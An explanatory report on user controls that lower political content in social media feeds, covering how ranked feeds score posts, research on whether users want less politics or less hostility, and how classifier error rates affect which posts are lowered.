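# Controls for Reducing Political Content in Social Media Feeds: Effects on Users and on Shared Public Knowledge

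## What is a political-content slider, and how does it change a feed?

A political-content slider is a setting that lets users see more or less political material in a social media feed. Some sliders move continuously, while others have a few fixed steps, such as the choice between less, standard and more politics offered by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The setting acts on ranked feeds, in which software selects a small number of posts from a very large pool and orders them. It typically works by down-ranking, which moves a post lower in the feed, where fewer people will see it, but doesn't remove it.

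A political-content slider lets people who find political posts tiresome or upsetting see fewer of them. The concern is that public debate needs some shared facts and a shared audience, and millions of individually adjusted feeds may provide neither. The extreme case is epistemic fragmentation, where people see such different information that they can no longer compare, check or discuss it together.

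Much of the disagreement about these controls comes from differences in which posts they lower in the feed. A topic control lowers posts on political subjects, whatever their tone, while a hostility control lowers posts that are toxic or attack the other side, whatever their subject. A topic control would lower a patient explanation of pension reform but not a vicious quarrel about a football referee, and a hostility control would do the reverse. It also matters who set the control, because a company that lowers politics by default, meaning for every user who doesn't change the setting, reaches many people who never asked for it.

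### How software builds a ranked feed

The mechanics are easiest to see in MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky whose settings panel exposes each stage of the ranking. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) credits it to Jonathan Stray, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, and Renée DiResta, of Georgetown University. MySky grew out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an experiment with alternative feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* (Ranking Challenge) describes the project, then named GreenEarth, as the production version of that work.

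A university group can do this on Bluesky because the network runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets outsiders supply their own ranking. Stray (2026) reported in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that the feed had more than 60,000 daily active users at the end of August. That is a respectable number for a research project, but its users sought out an unusual feed, and the figure includes people who never adjust a dial.

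Stray's description for developers, AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026), divides the work into four steps, which he calls a generalization of the pipeline the major platforms use.

The system first collects candidates, using several generators that each pull a few hundred possibly relevant posts from the whole network. MySky draws on people the user follows, posts those people liked, authors and topics the user has shown interest in, and posts that are popular across the network. The user sets each source's share, and raising one lowers the others. In the screenshot that DiResta and Kramer published, the shares are 30, 20, 25 and 25 percent, with a time window of seven days.

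Next, the system scores each candidate. One MySky score estimates engagement, the probability that the user will like, reply to or otherwise act on the post. The project uses a standard "two-tower" model, in which one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another does the same for the post. The model predicts engagement from how close the two lists are. Ordering a feed mainly by such predictions is called engagement-based ranking.

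MySky's other score estimates how constructive a post is. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise the score, while generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. The score builds on classifiers from the Perspective API, a text-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. An angry post can still score well if it helps people who disagree relate to each other.

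The system then combines each post's scores into a single number, using weights that reflect the feed's priorities. Large platforms combine many more predictions than MySky does. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X multiplies each of about sixty predictions by a weight and adds up the results. The predictions include the chances of a reply, a repost, a mute or a block. Facebook's recommender works in a broadly similar way. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, it uses signals such as past engagement with similar content to predict which public posts a person will find relevant and valuable, then puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top.

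The last step re-orders posts for variety. MySky applies one penalty to repeated authors and another to repeated topics, so that one prolific account or news story does not fill the screen. The topic penalty can reduce political content even for someone who has never asked for less of it. On the morning after an election, for example, when a large share of high-scoring posts concern the same result, it will push many of them down.

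### Where the politics setting enters

In the published screenshot, the ranking part of the panel has three dials: Engaging at 0.50, Constructive at 0.50 and Politics at 1.0, which is marked as the default. The first two look like weights that add up to a fixed total. The third looks like a multiplier, since multiplying by 1.0 leaves a score unchanged. The example below is based on that interpretation and uses invented scores to show how such a dial can work. It is not MySky's formula.

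Suppose that each post has an engagement score *E* and a constructiveness score *C*, both between 0 and 1, and that the final score is

*score = m × (w₁E + w₂C)*

where *w₁* and *w₂* are the two weights, and *m* is the politics setting for a political post and 1 for any other. Take a heated political post with *E* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.3, and a non-political post with 0.5 on both. At equal weights the political post gets 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 and the other gets 0.50, so politics leads. Turn the politics dial down to 0.5 and the political post falls to 0.275, far behind. It would have lost the lead much sooner, at any setting below about 0.91, because the two posts started close together.

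A third post shows the difference between topic and hostility. It is also political, but well argued and less exciting, with *E* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.8.

| Post | Equal weights, politics at 1.0 | Equal weights, politics at 0.5 | Engaging 0.3, Constructive 0.7, politics at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated political post | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| Reasoned political post | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.71 |
| Non-political post | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

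Turning down politics lowers both political posts, including the reasoned one that had ranked first on its merits. Shifting weight towards constructiveness moves the heated post below the non-political one and raises the reasoned post further. A user who dislikes politics would therefore want the politics slider, but one who dislikes shouting would be better served by a constructiveness slider, because the politics slider also lowers reasoned political posts.

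The slider has two limits. First, the system ranks posts against each other, so the slider's effect depends on which other posts are in the pool. Suppose the system has collected 80 candidates, 20 of them non-political, and the user reads 20 posts. A setting close to zero fills the whole visit with non-political posts, although the system hasn't deleted any political ones. If only 5 of the 80 are non-political, the user still sees 15 political posts at the same setting. A slider will therefore do less for people who follow mostly journalists and campaigners than for people who follow mostly cooks. Second, software must decide which posts are political before the system can apply the multiplier, and every mistake in that decision affects the ranking.

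The example also shows how much the default settings affect a feed. On this reading of the panel, a MySky user who changes nothing gets no reduction in politics but a substantial preference for constructive posts, because the project gave that score half the weight. DiResta and Kramer had the large platforms in mind when they wrote that "there's tremendous power in default settings". This is also true of their own feed, though a MySky user can see the setting and undo it.

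### The controls on offer in late 2026

Few products have a slider for political content. Most offer related tools, which differ in how precisely users can specify what they want to see less of.

Keyword mutes are the oldest and least precise of these controls. They hide posts that contain a chosen word or phrase, or rank them lower in the feed. A mute on "election" will hide a post about the election of a pope but miss one that attacks a candidate by name without using the word. However, keyword mutes don't require a trained classifier, and the user knows exactly what the rule is.

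Buttons on single posts give a vaguer signal. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced "Show more" and "Show less", which the company later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". Someone who presses "Not interested" on an angry post about immigration may want less of the subject, the author or the angry tone. The ranking system has to infer which, and the user cannot directly check whether it inferred correctly.

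Topic lists address part of that problem. Meta's "Your Algorithm" shows users the interests that its software has inferred from their behaviour and lets them edit the list. Ranking systems have long stored posts as embeddings, numerical coordinates that place similar posts close together. Instagram attributes "Your Algorithm" to language models, which can now give a cluster of similar posts a name that people understand, such as "men's fashion".

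In November, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Facebook users can add and remove topics or type what they want more of into a chatbot prompt. A newly added interest gets extra weight, but only for a limited period. Its effect is less certain than that of a fixed multiplier because it is combined with many signals from the user's behaviour and the extra weight is temporary.

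Substack, a newsletter company that now also runs a social feed, released a set of dials for adjusting the feed on October 14, 2026. Substack's *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) lists settings for more or less video, audio, longform writing and community features, along with keyword mutes, adjustable topics and automatic labels on AI-generated material. Most of these control format rather than political content, but the company also gives "snoozing politics for a week" as an example of what a reader might want. This topic control is less drastic than a permanent setting because it expires, so a reader can take a week off from politics without deciding to stop following it or having to remember to turn it back on.

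Plain-language requests are the newest kind of control. Bluesky's app Attie lets people build a feed by typing commands "in natural language", according to Sarah Perez's TechCrunch article *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*. In September 2026, MySky's developers were preparing a similar tool. It would give a language model the user's request and each post, and the model would return a relevance score that could be added to the weighted sum like any other signal.

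Written requests are attractive because they can separate things that a slider combines. Tech and Social Cohesion gives "keep the politics, but show me less outrage" as an example of a future request, which would be a hostility control. "No politics until Monday" would be a topic control. The same text box can produce either, depending on what people think to ask for, but users get no number showing how strongly the system has applied their request.

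### The terms in which researchers report effects

Experiments on feeds often test whether a change makes political opponents dislike each other less. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. Researchers commonly measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. The gap narrows to 45 if she warms to the other party by ten degrees, but also if she cools towards her own by ten degrees. A fall in affective polarization is usually good news, but it is worth checking whether people warmed to their opponents or cooled towards their own side.

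Researchers convert results into standard deviations to compare them across different scales. The standard deviation (SD) of a measure is roughly how far people typically fall from its average. If thermometer gaps in some population have an SD of 25 degrees, a treatment that narrows the average gap by 2.5 degrees has an effect of 0.1 SD. No individual would notice a shift that small in their own feelings, but it could still matter across a whole electorate. Reasonable people disagree about how large an effect must be to matter.

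Bridging means favouring posts that people on different sides value, or that show traits such as reasoning and respect. There are two ways to do this. One is to check who approves of a post and reward approval from both camps. The other is to judge only the text, as MySky's constructiveness score does. Judging the text is easier because a new post has no record of approval yet, but it assumes that a respectful tone is a fair sign that people on both sides will value the post. Tech and Social Cohesion report that MySky's longer-term aim is to take account of who responds to a post and where they sit in the network, partly because the divisions that matter in Philadelphia differ from those in Lagos or Karachi.

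### What "better served" can mean

Whether a slider is good for the person who uses it depends on the yardstick, and there are at least four in common use:

- **Satisfaction:** whether users say that they like the feed and find it relevant.
- **Mood:** whether they feel better or worse, during a session or over some weeks.
- **Time well spent:** whether they regard the time as worthwhile afterwards, which is a different matter from how long they stayed.
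- **Knowledge:** whether they know what is going on, including things that bear on how they vote.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge treated conflict, well-being and informational outcomes separately in its design, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and gathered evidence on them from both surveys and behaviour. Reduced conflict fits oddly on a list of benefits to the user, since much of the gain goes to people the user would otherwise have despised. Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, uses broader criteria for a good algorithm, including whether it is controllable, transparent, informative, trustworthy and constructive. The first two describe the user's power over the feed, regardless of what the user gets from it.

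Platforms have usually relied on engagement, which is easier to collect, but their own data show that it can conflict with stated preferences, or what users say they want to see. In 2022 Meta acknowledged that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. Tech and Social Cohesion reports the view of Ravi Iyer, an advocate of changes to engagement-based ranking, that platforms should attend to what people "want to want", meaning the more informative or higher-quality material they ask for even when they click on other things.

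Stated preferences are not infallible either. People may ask for the serious feed they think they ought to read and then leave it unopened.

Commercial measures may not track any of the four yardsticks. When Substack announced its dials, it cited the nearly 800,000 paid subscriptions its app had produced in six months as evidence that its feed was succeeding. A paid subscription is a better sign of considered interest than a click, and Substack's writers depend on the income. But subscriptions reveal little about whether readers were in a better mood, and because the figure predates the dials, it is not evidence that they work.

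These measures can also conflict. A user who sets politics close to zero for the three months before a local election may enjoy the feed more, feel calmer and spend less time on it without regret. On those measures, the slider has worked. But she may also miss the news that her polling place has moved. Much of what people learn about politics on social media comes through incidental exposure, which means seeing news while looking for something else, and a slider reduces that exposure. This loss is hard to detect by asking her how satisfied she is, because she can't know what she didn't see.

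## Do users want less politics, or less hostility?

People who complain about politics on social media may be tired of the subject itself or only of the hostility with which people discuss it. A topic control would address the first complaint, and a hostility control would address the second. Engagement data is a poor guide to which complaint is more common because it counts angry and friendly replies alike. Asking people about particular posts, ideally from their own feeds, provides better evidence.

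### What Twitter's algorithm added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that the ranking algorithm of Twitter (now X) selected for people with those they would have seen without it. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked timeline while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that the person followed. This baseline reflects whom the person chose to follow, so any extra anger in the ranked timeline comes from the algorithm's selection.

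Participants then judged every tweet, with the two sets shuffled together. They marked whether it was about a political or social issue and, if so, which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. For every tweet, they also said whether they "want to be shown tweets like" it when they use Twitter, choosing yes, indifferent or no. The researchers randomized only the order of the tweets and did not assign anyone to use one feed or the other for a period, so the results describe immediate reactions to single tweets.

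Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) gave a breakdown of the political tweets in an earlier version of the paper, under the same title:

| Share of political tweets | Newest first | Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |

On the researchers' intensity scales, tweet authors' anger in political tweets was 0.75 SD higher under the algorithm, and readers' own anger was 0.37 SD higher. The algorithm's political tweets also made readers feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side. Because readers might see hostility in any tweet they dislike, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and found the same pattern.

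Participants rated the algorithm's selections slightly higher than the baseline overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political selections 0.18 SD lower. Users' behaviour would have suggested the opposite, since Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in a seven-week experiment that switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement.

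Comparing political tweets with other political tweets holds the subject roughly constant. A general dislike of politics would lower both ratings and leave no gap between them, so something about the tweets the algorithm chose put people off. The extra anger is the obvious explanation, but those tweets were also more partisan, and more of them came from the other political side. Participants may have rated them lower because they came from opponents rather than because they were hostile. The result also doesn't show whether participants would have liked fewer political tweets of either kind. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole.

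### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that followed users' stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had rated as 1 if the person wanted to see it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. Its tweets were also less partisan and less hostile to political opponents.

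Nearly all of the improvement in the simulated feed, which was built from readers' own answers, came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before, so the feed seems to have worked only partly as a hostility control. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between the simulated feed and Twitter's ranking in how the tweets made readers feel about either side.

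This result shows the trade-off in user controls, which can make a feed more pleasant while removing opposing arguments and keeping hostility towards opponents. Suppose a reader supports a new rent law. Her feed has a post calling the law's supporters parasites, a calm post by a landlord explaining why he would sell his flats, and a post calling landlords parasites. She chooses to hide the first two and keep the third. Her feed becomes more pleasant and, on average, less angry. But she has lost the only post that explained the other side's argument and kept one that encourages her to despise them. The private gain and the public loss both come from her choices, so a system that follows her wishes more closely will increase both.

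Tied scores offer a partial way out of this conflict. With only three possible scores for twenty tweets, many tweets tie. If a reader says yes to six and is indifferent to nine, a ten-tweet feed has to include four of those nine, and she doesn't care which. When Milli and colleagues broke such ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's own camp. In the earlier version of the paper, they reported that this feed satisfied stated preferences just as well. The conflict is therefore sharpest where users have firm preferences, while the outcome depends on the designer's choice of default where they are indifferent.

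The simulation also had only twenty tweets to choose from. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so courteous tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A platform with thousands of candidates could offer more of them, and people might choose to see them. Milli and colleagues also cite work on Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side, by contrast, may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect before choosing a feed won't remove the tilt towards their own side.

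### How replies pull a feed away from a person's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, a Stanford-led study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (PNAS, August 2026), suggests why behaviour is such a misleading signal. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured participants' values using a standard psychological scheme, Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which distinguishes 19 values such as tradition, caring and rule conformity. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values that posts expressed.

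For each person, the researchers compared the order in which that person ranked the values with the order in which the algorithm favoured them. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, but the correlation for the algorithm's preferences among those posts was −0.15. People chose accounts that suited them, and the algorithm then tended to promote the posts that suited them less.

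Epstein and colleagues trace this to replies. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies showed almost no fit. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, a 2 percent chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a 54 percent chance of a like. The algorithm therefore shows people more posts like the ones they argue with, and when they argue with those too, it shows them still more. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, explained the underlying mistake in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*: people engage "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it".

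The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). Democrats replied to posts that clashed more with their values, which would speed up the loop. The posts that drew the most engagement across X also expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so Republicans were more often replying to posts they found congenial. Epstein told 404 Media that he could not yet say whether the main cause was the supply of right-wing content or a difference in how partisans react (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

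In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the researchers described the misalignment as more than four times greater for Democrats. That ratio is sensitive to small changes in the Republican figure, which is close to zero. The team's replication again found a gap between the parties but did not support the ratio, because the Republican figure turned slightly positive, at 0.04, while the Democratic one stayed near −0.20.

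The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The data on personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8 percent of those actions, about 65, were replies. The study was observational, and Epstein and colleagues write that the mechanism still needs a causal test. X has also changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in response to the 404 Media article that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". He said the company had recently boosted that prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

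If Bier is right, some of what users experienced as too much politics came from a formula that counted arguing as a sign of interest. Changing the formula would fix that for everyone, including people who never open a settings page. A topic control would be a clumsy fix because it would also hide the political posts that those users liked and reposted. Epstein and colleagues, however, measured values, and a polite post can still conflict with someone's values. Their results are better evidence against inferring what users want from their clicks than for any particular control.

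In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), members of the same team asked people directly which values they wanted to see. Users in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, set weights on those values, and the resulting feeds reflected their choices and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. The rent-law reader's problem arises here too. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", although he guessed that many people would ask for some variety if they had a moment to think.

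### What the polls ask

Polls show a similar gap between what people favour and what they use. Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 percent to 26 percent in a 2026 poll, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm to chronological feeds*. The heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44 percent to 38 percent.

Age may explain much of that reversal. In late August, Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) covered what appears to be the same poll and reported that the preference for chronological order was strongly linked to age. In a January 2025 YouGov online survey of 1,156 adult citizens, 51 percent of adults under 30 preferred an algorithmic display, compared with 16 percent of older adults. The younger group also used social media more, with 43 percent reporting at least five hours a day, compared with 13 percent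 of older adults. Other possible explanations are that heavy users learn to like the algorithm, as Sky TG24 suggests, or that people who like it stay longer.

Support for each system depends heavily on how the question is asked. When an earlier YouGov survey asked people to rate the systems separately, 76 percent called chronological display a good idea and 48 percent said the same of algorithmic display. Those figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of respondents approved of both. A question that makes people pick one system cannot show this overlap. YouGov's *Social Media Preferences* asked respondents to choose between newest-first order, selection by editors or a trusted user, and an algorithm described as weighing the user's interests and behaviour, a post's popularity and "the engagement it receives". It did not offer a ranked feed that users could adjust themselves,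 which is the kind of feed that would include a political-content slider.

Wanting a chronological feed isn't the same as wanting less politics either. A chronological feed shows whatever the followed accounts post, so someone who follows campaigners will see mostly campaigning.

The January 2025 survey came closer to the question of tone. Seventy-six percent of respondents said that social media companies have a responsibility to prevent harassment, and 70 percent said the same of hate speech and racist content. About half (48 percent) also thought companies should expose users to diverse perspectives, while 27 percent disagreed. But these answers concern companies' duties to the public, and a person can want harassment prevented without being bothered by much of it in her own feed. The support for diverse perspectives also seems at odds with the simulated feed, in which people's choices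 removed tweets from the other side.

None of these questions was about whether people want less political content. When Meta reduced political content for everyone, it cited feedback from users who wanted less, but even if a clear majority wanted "less politics," that would be hard to turn into a design.

### Three complaints that sound alike

Suppose a pollster found that most people were tired of politics on social media. Some of them might have had enough of the subject, some of the hostility, and some of hearing from the other side. All of them could use the same words, yet they would want different posts:

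| Political post | Tired of the subject | Tired of hostility | Tired of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, from own side | Unwanted | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Calm, from the other side | Unwanted | Acceptable | Unwanted |
| Attack on the other side | Unwanted | Unwanted | Acceptable |
| Attack on own side | Unwanted | Unwanted | Unwanted |

Everyone in the table rejects attacks on their own side, and people probably have such posts in mind when they complain about politics in their feeds. The general complaint is therefore almost useless for choosing a control. A designer would need to know how users react to calm political posts and to attacks on their opponents.

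On those posts, the simulated feed fits the last column better than the others. Tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side did not. Participants seem to have objected to hostility mostly when it was aimed at them, which complicates the view that people only want a more civil conversation. However, an average over 806 people can hide many who dislike all hostility, and with so few tweets to choose from, the pattern is suggestive at best.

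The inference that people want a topic control because they are tired of politics has the weakest support. When people rated individual tweets, they distinguished between one set of political tweets and another, which someone who was simply tired of the subject would have little reason to do. A topic control is certainly right for some people. A parliamentary aide who has spent twelve hours on a budget bill, for example, may want no politics in the evening, however polite. Nobody has established how large this group is. A fairly cheap study could do so by showing people non-political posts alongside all four kinds in the table and asking, as Milli and colleagues did, whether they want to see more like them.

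### Whether people mean what they say

All of this evidence relies on stated preferences, and economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more. People may describe the feed they wish they wanted, or give the answer that makes them look good.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested the aspirational part of this objection. The researchers first asked 898 people to rate how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models on these ratings, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it by the person's predicted actual preferences, by their predicted ideal preferences, or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed.

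People were less likely to choose the article based on their ideal preferences than the one based on their actual preferences (40 against 52 percent), and they enjoyed it less (3.52 against 4.02 on a seven-point scale). But they felt better off for having read it (3.91 against 3.20), thought their time was better spent, and were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. A user who sets a slider according to her ideals should therefore expect to find her feed less tempting and less enjoyable, but to regret using it less.

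The benefits were also self-reported, which is a weakness. A person who says she ought to read about personal finance may also feel obliged to say that it did her good. Evidence from the platforms helps a little because it concerns behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention.

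Social desirability bias is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't explain the results from the simulated feed. Participants who wanted to look fair-minded would have turned down attacks on their opponents, and on the whole they did not. In polls, the bias probably affects complaints about hostility and complaints about politics differently. Condemning hostility makes people look good, so polls likely overstate support for reducing it. Admitting a preference for skipping news about the budget is mildly embarrassing, so polls may undercount the people who would use a topic control.

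## Can software tell what counts as political?

Someone has to define "political" before a classifier can label posts for a topic control. Better software can fix errors in how the classifier reads posts, but it can't fix a definition that many users would reject.

### What platforms count as political

Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025) describes political posts as "potentially related to things like laws, elections or social topics". The Markup's *Instagram Creators* (2024) quoted a longer definition that once appeared in Instagram's settings. It covered posts about governments, elections and "social topics that affect a group of people" or society as a whole. Read literally, that definition includes school closures, vaccines and the price of insulin, along with most of the news.

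In January 2025, Meta dropped its policy of not recommending political posts from accounts that people don't follow. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" between political and other content, according to Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*. In the fuller statement printed by The Washington Times (2025), he also said that many people had clearly asked for political content. He was defending a change of policy, not reporting a test of classifiers. Meta also still offered a "less" setting for politics, which requires software to have some way to identify political posts.

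Other companies have defined political content differently. *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads* (Sosnovik and Goga, 2021) compared the advertising rules of four platforms. All four counted ads about candidates and elections as political, but only Facebook and TikTok also counted ads about social issues such as immigration.

Ordinary people disagree about what counts as political too. Sosnovik and Goga analysed 54,600 Facebook ads that volunteers had labelled without instructions, and at least one volunteer disagreed with the others on more than half of them. That overstates disagreement about ads in general, because the collection left out ads that nobody had called political. But it contains many of the cases that a classifier finds hard, and many of the disputes concerned health, civil rights and charities. In *Beyond the Link* (Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues,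 2025), trained coders who sorted 1,140 visits to news sites disagreed most about the economy, health and education.

These disagreements limit how accurate any classifier can be, because if it matches one person's judgement perfectly, it will get some cases wrong by another's. The classifiers that Sosnovik and Goga trained did well on ads that everyone considered political and worse on ads that only a few people considered political.

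### How software labels a post

The simplest method is a list of words. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) describes a weighted list for finding strongly political posts. General terms such as "government", "vote" and "policy" score 1, party terms such as "liberal" and "left" score 2, and hot-button terms such as "abortion", "wall" and "border" score 3. These weights can give a non-political sentence a higher score than a political one. "Turn left at the garden wall and follow the flower border" scores 8, while "The government lost the vote on its pension policy" scores 3.

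Keyword lists often flag posts that have nothing to do with politics. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which examined posts written by AI agents, 253 political keywords matched 168,591 posts, but GPT-4o and human annotators found 61 percent of them unrelated to politics. Short lists can also label too few items political, as happened with a dictionary that Martinez-Serra and colleagues applied to the web addresses of articles.

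A trained classifier learns from posts that people have labelled. Its recall is the share of political posts that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged posts that are political. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) relies on a classifier with 90.8 percent recall, 90.3 percent precision and 91.5 percent overall accuracy on 3,885 hand-labelled comments from Facebook and Reddit. Accuracy can be lower without this training. An off-the-shelf model in *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) reached only 74.8 percent at its best setting.

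A large language model can identify political content with only an instruction. Martinez-Serra and colleagues tested six models on news articles from five countries and found that most agreed well with human coders. Google's Gemma 3 did best, while a small Llama model labeled too many articles political. Some models missed few political articles but wrongly flagged nonpolitical ones. Wrong flags are the more damaging error for a topic control because they lower the ranking of posts the user never objected to.

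Results also depend on how the instruction is worded. Martinez-Serra and colleagues asked for material "strictly related to politics", which is much narrower than Meta's "potentially related". The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably misclassify fewer posts. But a stronger model can't resolve cases where the people checking its answers disagree, such as whether a post about insulin prices is political.

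### How much political content there is to find

How much a classifier's mistakes matter depends on how much political material it processes. The most detailed estimate for Facebook comes from Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They recruited 1,115 American users through a survey panel, and each user shared a list of the public pages and groups they followed, about 251,000 in total. Because of a cap in CrowdTangle, Meta's former tool for tracking public posts, the researchers sampled a random tenth of these pages and groups, which yielded 193 million posts from January 2012 to July 2023.

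The researchers labeled the posts with a Llama model that had correctly classified 97 percent of 500 test posts, half of them political. After weighting the sample to resemble the American population, they found that about 18 percent of the posts available to the average user were political. When all the posts are pooled, the share is 28 to 33 percent, depending on which of the paper's totals is used.

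Zaman and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the pages and groups by name:

| Kind of page or group | Number | Political share of its posts | Share of all political posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 458 | 70.5% | 16.3% |
| News | 1,051 | 58.6% | 43.7% |
| Non-political | 12,896 | 13.6% | 30.8% |
| Other | 2,648 | 31.1% | 9.2% |

Non-political pages and groups supplied nearly a third of the political posts. Someone who unfollowed every campaigner and newspaper would still see these posts, which is a good argument for a control that filters individual posts instead of accounts. But the estimate is sensitive to error. If the model wrongly flagged 3 percent of non-political posts, about a fifth of the posts it labeled political on these pages would be mistakes.

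Large differences between groups lasted throughout the decade. Political posts made up 12 percent of potential exposure for users aged 18 to 24 and 25 percent for those aged 65 and over. The share was about 14 percent for Hispanic users and about 20 percent for both Asian and White users. Men had more political content available to them than women did. The same slider setting would therefore affect about twice as much of the potential exposure of the oldest users as of the youngest.

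The study's main limitation is that it counts what followed pages and groups published, not what the feed showed. It omits friends' posts and recommendations, and followed sources supplied only 30 to 40 percent of feed views in 2021 and 2022. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Meta's own viewing data and found that political content made up a median of 6.9 percent of what American users saw in the summer of 2020. It also used Meta's internal classifier and a different sample of sources, so ranking may not explain the whole gap between the two studies' figures.

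Zaman and colleagues estimate that the political share of posts on Facebook rose 15.5 percent above its expected level in the year after a 2018 ranking update that favoured conversation, and that a 2021 effort to reduce political content left the share unchanged. These estimates have the same limit. Data on published posts can show how pages and groups changed their output after an update, but not how much political content the new ranking showed users.

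### What small error rates do to a feed

Suppose that 180 of 1,000 posts are political, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. These error rates are illustrative. The classifier lowers 162 political posts in the feed and misses 18. It also lowers 41 of the 820 other posts. About one in five of the 203 lowered posts is a mistake, even though the classifier labels 94 percent of all posts correctly.

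More generally, let *p* be the political share of the feed, *r* the share of political posts that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other posts that it wrongly flags. Then

*share of lowered posts that are mistakes = f(1 − p) / (rp + f(1 − p))*

The less politics there is in a feed, the larger this share becomes. With the same illustrative error rates, 1,000 posts would give:

| Political share of posts | Political posts lowered | Other posts lowered | Mistakes among lowered posts |
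|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% (median Facebook views, 2020) | 62 | 47 | 43% |
| 12% (supply for ages 18–24) | 108 | 44 | 29% |
| 18% (supply for the average user) | 162 | 41 | 20% |
| 25% (supply for ages 65 and over) | 225 | 38 | 14% |

Published precision figures can understate this problem because researchers often test classifiers on samples with a much larger share of political content than a feed has. If the figures for the classifier trained on labelled comments describe its performance on political comments, they imply that about 45 percent of the test comments were political and that it wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the nonpolitical ones. With the same error rates, its precision would fall from 90 percent to about 71 percent in a feed where 18 percent of posts were political.

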